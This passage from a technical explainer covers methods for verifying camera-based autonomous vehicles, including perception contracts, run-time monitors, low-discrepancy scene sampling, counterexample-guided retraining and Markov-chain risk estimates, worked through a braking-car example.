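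Engineers can test a local requirement on ordinary labelled images, without recording whole drives, and can concentrate on the few positions where an error matters. The industrial partner of Păsăreanu and colleagues uses their local requirements to help write the requirements for the network.

### Monitoring the network without knowing the true state

The weakest assumption could also serve as a run-time monitor, a program that checks each estimate during operation and stops the automatic steering if the sequence of estimates becomes unsafe. But a monitor couldn't check the full assumption directly, because it refers to the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft needs its camera and network to estimate.

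Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest taking the true position from another sensor where one exists. They also ran the algorithm with the true positions hidden, which produces an assumption about the estimates alone. They repeated this with finer and finer position bands, always with three bands for the angle:

| Position bands | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Computing time |
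|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

Each extra band adds only three states to the assumption, so even the largest monitor is small enough to run on board. But going from 51 to 101 bands made the assumption take 28 times as long to compute.

An assumption about estimates alone can work here because the model has a known start and no wind. Each estimate determines a steering command, and each command determines the next position, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from past commands. A real aircraft would drift from the calculated position, so the monitor would have to allow for several possible positions and accept only estimates that are safe in all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that sometimes no acceptable sequence of estimates is left. Even in their model, the probability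 that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

The braking car is a worse case. A flawless network also returns six "no obstacle" labels in a row on an empty road, so a monitor that receives only the labels can't distinguish an empty road from a missed obstacle 45 m ahead. It would have to brake in both situations. The six-image requirement is useful for designing and testing the network, but the car can't check it while driving.

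In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) deal with the unknown position by having the network return a set of possible positions instead of one. They use labelled images to adjust the size of the sets so that the true position is inside with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The controller may then take only actions that are safe for every position in the set.

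This was tested on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with a monitor that relied on a single estimate. But sometimes no action was safe for every position in the set, and the robot got stuck. At 95%, this was rare enough that the robot completed more runs overall. At higher levels, the sets grew and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer. The 95% also applies only to images like those used for the adjustment, and a robot that takes different actions will encounter different images.

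### How large an error is safe

For a network that returns numbers, the requirement is a set of acceptable outputs at each true state. For example, the car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at the first distance estimate of 40 m or less. At a true distance of 35 m it has to brake now, so the estimate can be at most 5 m too long. At 37 m any estimate is acceptable, because the car can still brake in time after the next image. Estimates that are too short never make the car violate the specification "never touch the obstacle".

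Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, computed such sets for a simulated electric vehicle that has to stay in its lane. Its network, LaneNet, finds the lane markings, from which the software calculates the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. Hsieh and colleagues divided the possible positions and angles into cells, for example 0.3 m by 3 degrees. For each cell they did the following:

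1. They ran the network on at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts its typical output from the true values. This output is the centre of the safe set. If the network has a consistent bias, the centre is slightly away from the truth.
2. They used an optimiser to find the closest output to the centre that would make the vehicle's next state unacceptable.
3. They set the radius of the safe set just below that distance.

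Hsieh and colleagues call a next state unacceptable if the vehicle's tracking error, a combination of distance and angle, is larger than in the current state. This is much stricter than requiring the vehicle to stay in its lane, but it lets them prove safety one step at a time. They used a program that checks C code to confirm that the error never grows if every output is inside its safe set.

Hsieh and colleagues then measured how often the real network's outputs fell inside the safe sets. With the smallest cells, the share was over 90% in several places but close to zero around the lane centre. The tracking error is already almost zero there, so nearly any mistake increases it, and the radius of the safe set shrinks to zero. They aren't worried about this, because the vehicle is in the middle of its lane and pointing the right way. When they changed the formula for the tracking error, the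 low-scoring area moved as they expected, which supports their explanation.

A low score can therefore come from a strict safety condition or from the shape of the set, as well as from a bad network. Hsieh and colleagues use circles, whose radius depends on the distance to the nearest dangerous output in any direction. For the braking car, a limit of 5 m in both directions would reject an estimate that is 10 m too short, even though that error only makes the car brake earlier.

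Smaller cells gave higher scores, as did testing only on two-lane roads instead of a mixture of roads. The same patterns appeared with a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the scores as probabilities of safety, because they spread their test images evenly over each cell, and a real vehicle wouldn't spend equal time in every part of a cell.

### Perception contracts

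Safe sets like these are an early form of the perception contracts from Sayan Mitra's team. A contract assigns a set of permitted outputs M(x) to each true state x, and it has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and every environment it covers, the real network's output is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the network is replaced with a stand-in that may return anything in M(x), the system still satisfies its specification.

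The arbitrary classifier is the largest possible contract. Every network conforms to it, but it is correct only for the starts in U±. The perfect classifier is the smallest contract and is correct for every start in U+, but only a flawless network conforms to it. A useful contract has to be between the two, large enough that the real network conforms to it but small enough that the safety proof still works.

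When no such contract exists for all conditions, engineers can exclude some. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera. A program learns a contract from sampled images and computes every path the aircraft could take under it. If some paths leave the permitted corridor, the program splits the set of starting positions, drops the lighting conditions in which the network's errors are large, and learns a new contract. If all the paths from some set of starting positions leave the corridor, it reports a counterexample.

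After 12 rounds, the program had found lighting conditions in which it could prove the landing safe for one set of starts. It excluded some conditions with otherwise normal light because glare hid the runway when the sun was at certain angles. In dim light, however, the sun helped. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the permitted conditions, and all stayed in the corridor. In the excluded conditions, eight out of ten left it.

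The proof assumes full conformance, which Li and colleagues didn't reach. They aimed for 90%. To be 99.9% confident that a measured share is at most one percentage point too high, they needed about 34,500 samples, from the formula

n = −ln(0.001) / (2 × 0.01²).

They took 40,000 samples, and the estimates met the contract in 92.4% of them. In the 30 simulated landings the share was higher, at 98.6%, but about 14 estimates per landing still fell outside the contract. The safe landings are good evidence that these errors were harmless, but the proof doesn't cover such errors. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out that contracts can't quantify how safe a system is when its network breaks them.

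More recent work uses contracts to correct the network while the vehicle is driving. A contract gives the possible outputs for a known state, but during driving only the output is known and the possible states must be worked out from it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore inverts the contract, estimating the possible error from the network's output. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, also give the controller the most dangerous state that could have produced the output. If the braking car's estimate is 42 m and the true distance could be anything from 36 to 48 m, the controller receives 36 m and brakes.

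Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that follows another car along a lane. They combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen because they were bad. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with the real networks. The correction prevented 33 of those 45 failures. The corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception, so the correction didn't keep the car safe by making it drive very slowly.

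In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the predicted set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The method also assumes that an action that is safe in a more dangerous state is safe in a less dangerous one, similar to the ordering in a monotone system. This assumption suits the braking car, although braking early could still cause a rear-end collision.

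Other researchers have tightened the limits on errors. Earlier statistical methods often let the limit vary with time, but errors may depend more on the state, for example because images blur at high speed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* divides the states into regions and uses measured errors to set a separate limit for each. For a simulated car climbing a hill and a small racing car, this produced considerably smaller sets of reachable states than limits that vary with time.

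A program can also calculate the network's possible outputs instead of sampling them. In the learned camera model of *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, quantities such as lighting vary within fixed ranges, so a program can bound the network's response to every image the model can produce. On an emergency-braking benchmark with greyscale images from an older image generator, the method reached a verdict for every starting state, while the best previous tool had left 38% undecided. With colour images from the new camera model, it reached a verdict for over 80% of starting states.

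This rules out many label sequences that an arbitrary classifier could produce. For example, 84 misses in a row are impossible if the network recognises the obstacle in every kind of light the model covers. The model still allows the light to change completely from one image to the next, so it includes some runs that could not happen.

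## Searching for real misclassifications that cause a collision

The engineer has to put the real network back into the simulation and render images to find out whether it ever makes the errors that cause a crash from the region of uncertainty.

Take the start at 20 m/s and 45 m. The braking car hits the obstacle only if the network misses it in all six images between 45 m and 35 m. The engineer therefore looks for a scene in which that happens, such as a dark car at dusk. The search has five steps:

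1. Describe the scene with a few parameters, such as the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the image.
2. Render images only for distances in the region of uncertainty.
3. Run the network on each image and compare its label with the ground-truth label.
4. For scenes with errors, run the full simulation with the real network, rendering a new image every tenth of a second.
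5. If the car crashes, save the run as a counterexample. If it doesn't, record the error as harmless in that run.

Step 3 takes much less computation than step 4 because it doesn't simulate the car. For the example car, it is almost enough to determine whether real misclassifications cause a collision. The car travels at a steady 20 m/s until it brakes, so the engineer knows in advance where the camera will take all six images. If a car adjusts its speed after every label, its later positions depend on the earlier labels, so the engineer needs the full simulation.

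### Describing an image with three numbers

A few facts about the scene determine most of the 1.8 million numbers in an image. Dreossi and colleagues used pictures of one car on a desert highway and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1, so every scene is a point in a cube.

The function γ maps each point in the cube to a picture. For example, γ(0, 0, 0) is dark, with the car close by on the left, and γ(1, 1, 1) is bright, with the car far away on the right. The function α maps a picture back to its three coordinates. Nobody has to label the pictures, because the program that draws them also places the car.

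The starting state determines the distance parameter. Dreossi and colleagues set the scale by hand, placing 40 m at 0.2 and 56 m at 0.28, so 1 corresponds to 200 m. The region of uncertainty in their chart runs from 30 to 60 m, or 0.15 to 0.3 on this scale. But they sampled the whole cube, so only about 150 of their 1,000 scenes would have shown the car at a distance where the label could matter. Sampling all 1,000 scenes from that range would have covered it almost seven times as densely.

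### Spreading the samples evenly

A 10 × 10 × 10 grid tests only ten brightness levels and can miss a narrow band between two of them. Grids have the same weakness on the safety chart. A random sample of 1,000 points tests 1,000 different brightness levels, but the points form clumps and leave gaps.

Low-discrepancy sequences avoid both problems. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes in the cube, between the share of points in the box and the box's share of the volume. If the discrepancy is low, a box that fills a tenth of the cube should contain about 100 of 1,000 points.

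The Halton sequence is one such sequence. It uses a different prime base for each parameter. A parameter's value at the nth point comes from writing n in that parameter's base, reversing the digits and putting them after the radix point. For example, 6 is 110 in base 2, so its Halton value is 0.011 in base 2, which is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. In base 3, 6 is 20, which gives 0.02, or 2/9. In base 5, it is 11, which gives 0.11, or 6/25.

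For the braking car, let the obstacle's sideways position run from 1 m left to 1 m right of the lane centre, its distance from 30 to 60 m and the brightness from 0 to 1:

| Point | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 5 | Sideways position | Distance | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | centre | 40 m | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.5 m left | 50 m | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 3/5 | 0.5 m right | 33.3 m | 0.6 |
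| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 4/5 | 0.75 m left | 43.3 m | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 1/25 | 0.25 m right | 53.3 m | 0.04 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 6/25 | 0.25 m left | 36.7 m | 0.24 |

New points keep falling into the largest gaps, so the engineer can stop at any time and still have fairly even coverage. With a grid, the engineer has to fix the number of points in advance.

Dreossi and colleagues used a lattice sequence for their 1,000 highway scenes. In a sequence of m points, the first coordinate of point i is i/m. Each further coordinate is the fractional part of the product of i and an irrational number. With √2, those fractional parts begin 0.414, 0.828, 0.243.

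*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes *AIProbe*, a testing tool that uses Latin hypercube sampling instead. This method divides each parameter's range into as many slots as there are samples and uses every slot once. AIProbe then gives each generated task to a separate planning program. If the planner solves a task that the tested system fails, the system is at fault. If the planner also fails, the task may be impossible. The chart for the perfect classifier serves a similar purpose for the braking car.

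Covering the parameter space evenly gets harder with more parameters. In 14 dimensions, the last two coordinates of a Halton sequence use the primes 41 and 43 as bases. In those two dimensions, the first 40 points are (1/41, 1/43), (2/41, 2/43) and so on, which all lie on one line. Scrambling the digits helps, but no method can cover 14 dimensions well with 1,000 points, because splitting every range in half already produces 16,384 boxes.

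### Fitting a simple function to the network's answers

To find patterns among the sampled labels, Dreossi and colleagues fit a simple function to them. It predicts the network's label anywhere in the cube by interpolating between the samples. Their program builds it in a loop:

1. Sample some scenes, render them and record the network's labels.
2. Interpolate between all the labels collected so far.
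3. Sample a fresh set of scenes and measure how often the fitted function disagrees with the network.
4. If the disagreement is above a chosen limit, add more samples and repeat.

Nothing guarantees that the loop ends, although Dreossi and colleagues say that it always did in practice.

They applied this to two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, which were well known in 2017 and are now far behind current networks. On 300 random test scenes, the fitted function disagreed with AlexNet on 26 (an error of 0.0867) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (0.1733). These errors measure how closely the function fits each network, not how accurate the network is. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more pictures than AlexNet did.

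The better network may have been harder to fit because its errors were more scattered. Interpolation reproduces a solid block of errors well but isolated errors badly, and the samples included an Inception-v3 error surrounded by correct answers. To be useful, a fit must also disagree with the network less often than a function that always predicts "car", which disagrees exactly as often as the network misses the car.

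The fitted function for AlexNet suggested where to look. The network tended to miss the car when it was in the middle of the road but recognise it in either lane. In dark pictures, with a brightness of 0.2, the misses included cars at sideways positions from 0.4 to 0.5.

### Replaying the errors in the 2017 study

Dreossi and colleagues then took starts from the region of uncertainty, paired them with pictures that AlexNet was likely to get wrong, and ran the full Simulink model. For two of the resulting collisions, they also moved the car in the picture to the side and ran the model again:

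| Start | Sideways position in the picture | Robustness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | 0.5 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 0.5 | −23.86 | collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 1.0 | 9.09 | safe |
| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.5 | −24.38 | collision |
| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.0 | 12.41 | safe |

The sideways test is good evidence that the label caused the collision. The model measures only the distance along the road, so moving the car sideways in the picture doesn't take it out of the way. Speed, distance and brightness also stayed the same, so only the network's answer could change the outcome.

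Other candidates were harmless. The start at 28 mph and 50 m had a robustness of 9.93, and two others had 7.40 and 7.67. Dreossi and colleagues mark these misclassifications as "benign", but in the region of uncertainty, a run in which every label is wrong ends in a crash by definition. Either the network recognised the car for at least part of these runs, or the starts lie just outside the true region. The first explanation seems more likely, because the robustness values are close to those of the runs in which moving the car sideways corrected the label.

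The isolated Inception-v3 error was harmless because it occurred at 4.88 m, well within the radar's range. A search confined to the region of uncertainty would never have rendered that picture.

The main weakness of these results is that one picture represents a whole run. At 25 mph, a car takes 0.9 seconds to go from 40 m to 30 m, and a camera running at 10 frames per second captures nine images in that time. The collision is realistic only if the network keeps missing the car as it grows larger in the image. This is plausible because AlexNet's errors formed a block, but the simulation assumed it instead of testing it.

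The assumption can determine whether the braking car crashes. Suppose the network misses the obstacle at 45 m and would detect it at 43 m. If the engineer reuses the first label for the rest of the run, the radar starts the brakes at 30 m and the car crashes with a robustness of −3.3 m. If the simulator renders a new image at 43 m, the car brakes there and stops with 9.7 m to spare.

### The cow detector

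In the second study of Dreossi and colleagues, a driving simulator from the online school Udacity renders new images as the car moves. The car follows a fixed route, and a small network detects cows in the images. They trained the network on 800 road images, and it classified 95% of another 200 correctly.

In this study, Dreossi and colleagues searched directly for the network's errors instead of using the perfect and worst-case classifiers. They varied the cow's sideways position (within 4 m either way), its rotation, and the strength of red in the image, sampling these three parameters with a Halton sequence and with a grid. Both methods found a cluster of errors in the same corner of the parameter space, and the Halton sequence also found an isolated error. When they ran the simulator with the misclassified scenes, most ended in a collision.

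The study shows that a network with 95% accuracy can fail persistently enough to cause a crash, at least in a simulator. But a collision alone doesn't prove that the network was responsible, because the car might have been going too fast to stop even with perfect labels. Rerunning each crash with the ground-truth label would show whether it was, with little extra work.

### Closed-loop searches in newer systems

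In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rerun each crash. They tested Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, in the CARLA driving simulator. Their program varies the weather and other vehicles' routes and speeds in four situations, such as merging onto a highway or turning left at a junction.

The program keeps a collection of promising scenarios and changes them to produce new ones. A scenario scores higher if the perception error is large, the other modules make few errors and the car comes close to hitting something. The program makes small changes to high-scoring scenarios and larger ones to the rest. This search is more targeted than one that only minimises the car's distance to obstacles, which tends to find failures in whichever module fails most easily.

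In three-hour runs, the program found an average of 55.3 collisions caused by perception across the four situations. The best of the other methods found 18.3 and random search 7.7. Each scenario took 176 seconds, 98% of which was simulation, so a three-hour run could test only about 60 scenarios.

To check what caused the collisions, Wang and colleagues reran them with object positions taken from the simulator instead of the perception module's output. This removed the danger in 89.2% of them. In the rest, the later modules still made unsafe decisions despite correct inputs. The reruns apply the perfect-classifier test to individual crashes after the search.

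The rerun is stronger evidence than the program's own measure of perception error. As published, that measure averages over the objects the system detected, so an obstacle the system misses entirely may not count. The program also checks for errors only in the last half second before a collision. The braking car's decisive sixth miss, at 35 m, comes about 2.5 seconds before impact, so the program would overlook it.

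Most perception errors in Pylot did no harm. Wang and colleagues took 100 normal drives and randomly resized or shifted the boxes that Pylot draws around other road users. On average, 3% of the drives failed with changes of up to 10%, 6% with changes of up to 20%, and 19% with changes of up to 50%.

The usual scores for detectors don't measure how dangerous an error is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing one 10 m straight ahead.

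*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares several ways of running a detector on 155 simulated routes, with three random seeds each. A route-following program steers, and a braking controller reacts to the detector's output. The comparison excludes side and rear impacts, and any frontal collision in which the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact. This threshold is the time needed to stop from speed v at 6 m/s² plus a short reaction time, or 3.7 seconds at 20 m/s. Braking could not have prevented most collisions on these routes, so a search that counted them all would mostly find crashes unrelated to the detector.

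### Rendered images and missing parameters

A counterexample found in a simulator may not occur on a real road. The network might miss a rendered car because the rendered paint reflects no light, yet recognise the same car in a photograph. The network may also recognise every rendered car but miss real ones, which is more dangerous because the search then finds no counterexample.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* requires a substitute camera to match the real one only in what the controller responds to, so the rendered image doesn't have to look real to a person. For the braking car, the rendered and real images should get the same label. An engineer can test this by photographing an obstacle at 45, 43, 41 m and so on, rendering the same scenes and comparing the labels.

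Matching labels are still weak evidence about scenes that nobody photographed. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real road images with synthetic versions from ten image generators. They tested three networks, which predict steering, drivable road area or lane lines, and searched for the smallest change to each image that shifted the network's output. This change shows which parts of the image the output depends on. Generators whose images looked more realistic, or produced outputs closer to those for the real images, weren't reliably better at preserving the parts the network relied on. For example, a network might recognise a rendered car by its unnaturally sharp shadow and fail on a cloudy day when there is no shadow.

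The best check is to recreate a few counterexamples with a real car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a test in an empty parking lot. The testers used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle into the car's path. They also ran a control test without the dummy, which shows whether the car brakes for the dummy or for the parked vehicle.

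A search can also miss an error because it doesn't vary the parameter that causes it. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, varied 14 parameters, including the background, the car models and the contrast. Among 500 errors of a detector called squeezeDet, the combination that kept recurring was a white car driving away on a forest road with the other cars facing the camera. The three-parameter highway search could not have found this combination because it always used the same car and the same desert.

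Leaving out parameters can also suggest the wrong cause. Dreossi and colleagues used the same road background in every test picture, so something in that background could have caused AlexNet to miss cars in the middle of the road. They thought it missed them because the training data contained too few such cars, but AlexNet's training set, ImageNet, is a general collection of photographs.

Tests on ordinary detectors can help to choose the parameters. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested five networks on stop signs in CARLA, including versions of the widely used YOLO detector. Fog and a low sun reduced performance the most, and the networks did worse at greater distances. Vassilev and colleagues judge detection against the stopping distance, which they put at 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt for a driver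 at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time. A search that includes rain therefore has to account for its effect on braking as well as on the image. If the physics changes, the engineer also has to recompute the region of uncertainty.

### When the search finds nothing

If the network fails in 0.1% of the scene space, the probability that 1,000 random scenes all miss the failures is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If an engineer tests 1,000 random scenes and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident only that the network fails in less than about 0.3% of the space. That bound doesn't apply directly to the road, where fog and low sun occur at different rates than in the random sample.

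*CARE* (2026) tests a method for deciding where a lidar should look when it can scan only part of its surroundings. It uses 245 simulated drives, including some in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. In some drives, the simulated camera missed up to 40% of objects or reported them two frames late. No drive ended in a collision, but the paper does not claim that the system is ready for use. The simulated camera took object positions from the simulator and added artificial errors, so the drives did not test how a real network fails.

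In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues write that the procedure can prove the system safe if the analysis finds no network errors and a verifier proves that no other fault can violate the specification. This holds only if the analysis of the network is exhaustive, because the proof requires that there be no errors, and a thousand well-spread samples can only support the conclusion that errors are rare.

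### Updating the region

If an error doesn't lead to a crash, the Berkeley procedure updates the region of uncertainty and passes it back for another round. The published algorithm covers only one round, so the engineer has to decide what the update removes.

The engineer should keep the region as a set of combinations of start and scene, and remove only those that the simulation has tested. Suppose the network misses the obstacle at 45 m in a bright scene but detects it at 43 m, and the car stops. This clears one combination of speed, distance, sideways position and brightness, but the same start may still end in a crash at dusk.

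A larger update requires a fact about the network that holds across many scenes. If the network detected the obstacle in every image taken within 40 m of it, the engineer could replace the always-wrong classifier with one that is wrong only beyond 40 m. At 20 m/s, the car would then brake no later than 38 m from the obstacle and stop in time. For starts beyond 40 m, the lower limit of the region would rise from 19.0 to about 21.3 m/s. Samples can suggest such a fact but cannot prove it, so the smaller region can only guide further searching.

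The next round should concentrate on scenes that came close to failing. Robustness measures this only coarsely. From 45 m at 20 m/s, it can only be 11.7, 9.7, 7.7, 5.7, 3.7, 1.7 or −3.3 m, depending on which image, if any, first gets the right label, so small changes in brightness often don't affect it. The network's confidence changes more gradually, so an optimiser can search for the scene that minimises the highest "obstacle" confidence among the six images, and stop once all six labels are wrong.

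*VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit from the same line of research, offers both kinds of search. Its passive samplers spread points out to find varied errors, while its active samplers use earlier results to find more errors like those already found.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Counterexamples can also serve as training data. In their work on squeezeDet, Dreossi and colleagues trained the detector on 1,500 synthetic images, searched for images it got wrong, added 750 of them to the training set and trained it again. They compared this with the usual way of extending a training set, which crops, flips and blurs existing images. The test set was a mixture of new images that the original detector had got wrong:

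| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| With cropped, flipped and blurred images | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| With randomly sampled errors | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| With Halton-sampled errors | 0.798 | 0.883 |

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars it finds. Training on errors helped much more than altering old images, and the choice of sampler made a smaller difference.

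It's less clear how quickly each sampler finds errors. In 10,000 tries, random sampling found 103, the Halton sequence found 287, and sampling only the kinds of scene that had caused errors before found 329. But the same paper also reports that finding an error took 92 seconds with Halton and 30 seconds with random sampling. Both results can be true only if each Halton try took more than eight times as long as a random one, and nothing about the sequence itself explains that.

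Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the team stopped the fourth after more than 50. They describe the growing difficulty of the search as an informal measure of increasing assurance. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to errors that their image generator can produce. A detector can do very well on the generator's 35 backgrounds and still fail on another road.

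Fewer errors in the network don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues retrained the cow detector on its counterexamples. The retrained detector reached about 92% accuracy on the validation images, but the car still hit the cow in the scenes that had caused collisions, though at a lower speed because the network detected the cow earlier. For the braking car at 20 m/s, braking at 32 m instead of 30 m lowers the impact speed from 6.3 to 4 m/s, although both runs violate the specification.

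They also tried a training rule that penalises only confident mistakes. With one setting, accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 11% to 89%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 69% to 50%. The network may simply have stopped distinguishing cows from empty roads, rather than trading accuracy on one set of images for accuracy on the other. Its average log-loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, was 0.70 on the ordinary images, about the same as the 0.69 a network would score by giving both labels a probability of 50% every time.

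Better detectors can make individual braking decisions worse too. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) looks at frames in which switching detectors affected the car's braking. Three upgrades from a small YOLO model raised the share of objects found from 50% to between 54% and 56%, but made 41–44% of the affected decisions worse. The benefit came mainly from larger improvements in the other frames.

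After retraining, the engineer has to repeat the search in the full system, because the new network may fail where the old one succeeded. For the same reason, any reduction of the region based on the old network's behaviour is no longer valid. The charts for the perfect and always-wrong classifiers remain valid because they don't depend on the network.

The repeated search should also check for other kinds of accident. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) added emergency braking to a driving model. Of 35 simulated scenes in which the car had previously caused a collision, 9 still ended in a collision that was its fault, 9 received full marks, and 11 ended with another vehicle hitting the car from behind. A search that tests only "never touch the obstacle" would count those 11 as successes.

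## Using measured error rates in place of the two extremes

A car that starts braking at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, stops with 11.7 m to spare if its classifier's labels are perfect and crashes if they are always wrong. Neither result depends on the network in the car, so both are the same for a network that misses one obstacle in ten as for one that misses one in ten thousand. Assuming an arbitrary classifier doesn't help either, because every start above 19.0 m/s then counts as unsafe, however far away the obstacle is.

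A third stand-in, a probabilistic classifier, uses the real network's error rate, which the engineer measures on labelled images. It takes the correct label from the environment model and replaces it with a wrong one at that rate. Because the errors are random, the result for each starting state is a probability of collision.

### Six misses in a row

From 20 m/s and 45 m, the car crashes only if the network misses the obstacle in all of the first six images. Suppose it misses 10% of obstacles at these distances. If the misses are independent, so that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, the probability of a crash is

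0.1⁶ = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Suppose all the misses have one cause. On one approach in ten, the low sun shines into the lens and the network misses the obstacle in all six images. On the other nine approaches it misses nothing. The miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of a crash is now 10% as well. A fleet that meets a million such obstacles a year would have about 100,000 crashes, compared with about one if the misses were independent.

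Real networks are probably somewhere in between. All four networks in this table miss 10% of obstacles, so an ordinary test set can't tell them apart:

| How the misses are related | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001% |
| Glare on 1% of approaches; the network misses 90% of images in glare and 9.2% otherwise | 0.53% |
| After a miss, the network misses the next image 90% of the time | 5.9% |
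| Glare on 10% of approaches; the network misses every image in glare | 10% |

In the second row, glare affects only one approach in a hundred, but it makes a crash about 5,300 times as likely as it would be if misses were independent.

The calculation that treats misses as independent gets less believable as the car takes more images. A car that starts at 60 m has time for 14 images, so the formula gives a risk of one in 100 trillion. The brakes would fail far more often than that. If the misses share one cause, the risk from 60 m is still 10%.

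Averaging the miss rate over distance never understates the risk, because the product of six rates is never larger than the sixth power of their average. If the six rates fall from 15% at 45 m to 5% at 35 m in equal steps, their product is 0.7 in a million, while the sixth power of their 10% average is 1 in a million. Averaging over weather or lighting, however, makes the risk look too small, because almost all of it comes from the bad conditions.

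To find out how the misses are related, the engineer has to record whole approaches instead of separate images. In 1,000 recorded approaches, the network in the last row would miss all six images about 100 times. If a network never missed all six in 1,000 approaches, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of six misses is below about 0.3%. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million approaches. Assuming independence is tempting because a few hundred images would then be enough.

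### Confusion matrices and Markov chains

One miss rate is enough for a car whose classifier has two labels and a specification that false alarms can't violate. Other systems need a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the network returned. Each cell contains the number of test images with that pair of labels.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used such tables for TaxiNet, the network that helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Their industrial partner supplied 11,108 images. For the aircraft's heading, the network gave these answers:

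| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each number by the total for its row gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network identifies the heading correctly with a probability of 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%. It recognises a left heading 95.7% of the time but a right heading only 51.6% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the position of the camera may explain the difference.

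These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the state is the aircraft's true position, in one of five bands, and its true heading. Each step of the chain has three parts:

1. Draw an estimated position and an estimated heading, using the rows for the true ones.
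2. Let the controller choose left, right or straight ahead from these estimates.
3. Move the aircraft to its next true state.

A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published matrices. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. There is a 61% chance that the controller keeps it straight, a 27% chance that it steers right, and a 12% chance that it steers left. After a right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, where the network does badly. There is then a 3.7% chance that the controller steers right again, which takes the aircraft past its permitted angle. After a left turn, the chance of a second left turn is below 0.01%. The aircraft therefore has about a 1% chance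 of turning too far within two steps, almost always to the right. Neither the size of this risk nor its direction can be worked out from an overall heading accuracy of 70%.

The checker took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, because the model's size depends on the number of labels, not on the size of the network.

The chain draws errors independently at each step, so if a tyre mark on the taxiway makes the network report "left" in one image, the model doesn't make "left" any more likely in the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume independent samples from fixed conditions. They also draw the errors in position and heading separately, although one blurred image could easily cause both. A single matrix for position and heading together would capture these joint errors, but it would have many more cells, leaving fewer images to estimate each one.

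Another problem is that the chain treats one error as impossible because the table has a zero for it. None of the 2,101 images of a left heading was labeled "right", but even if the images are independent, this only shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.14%.

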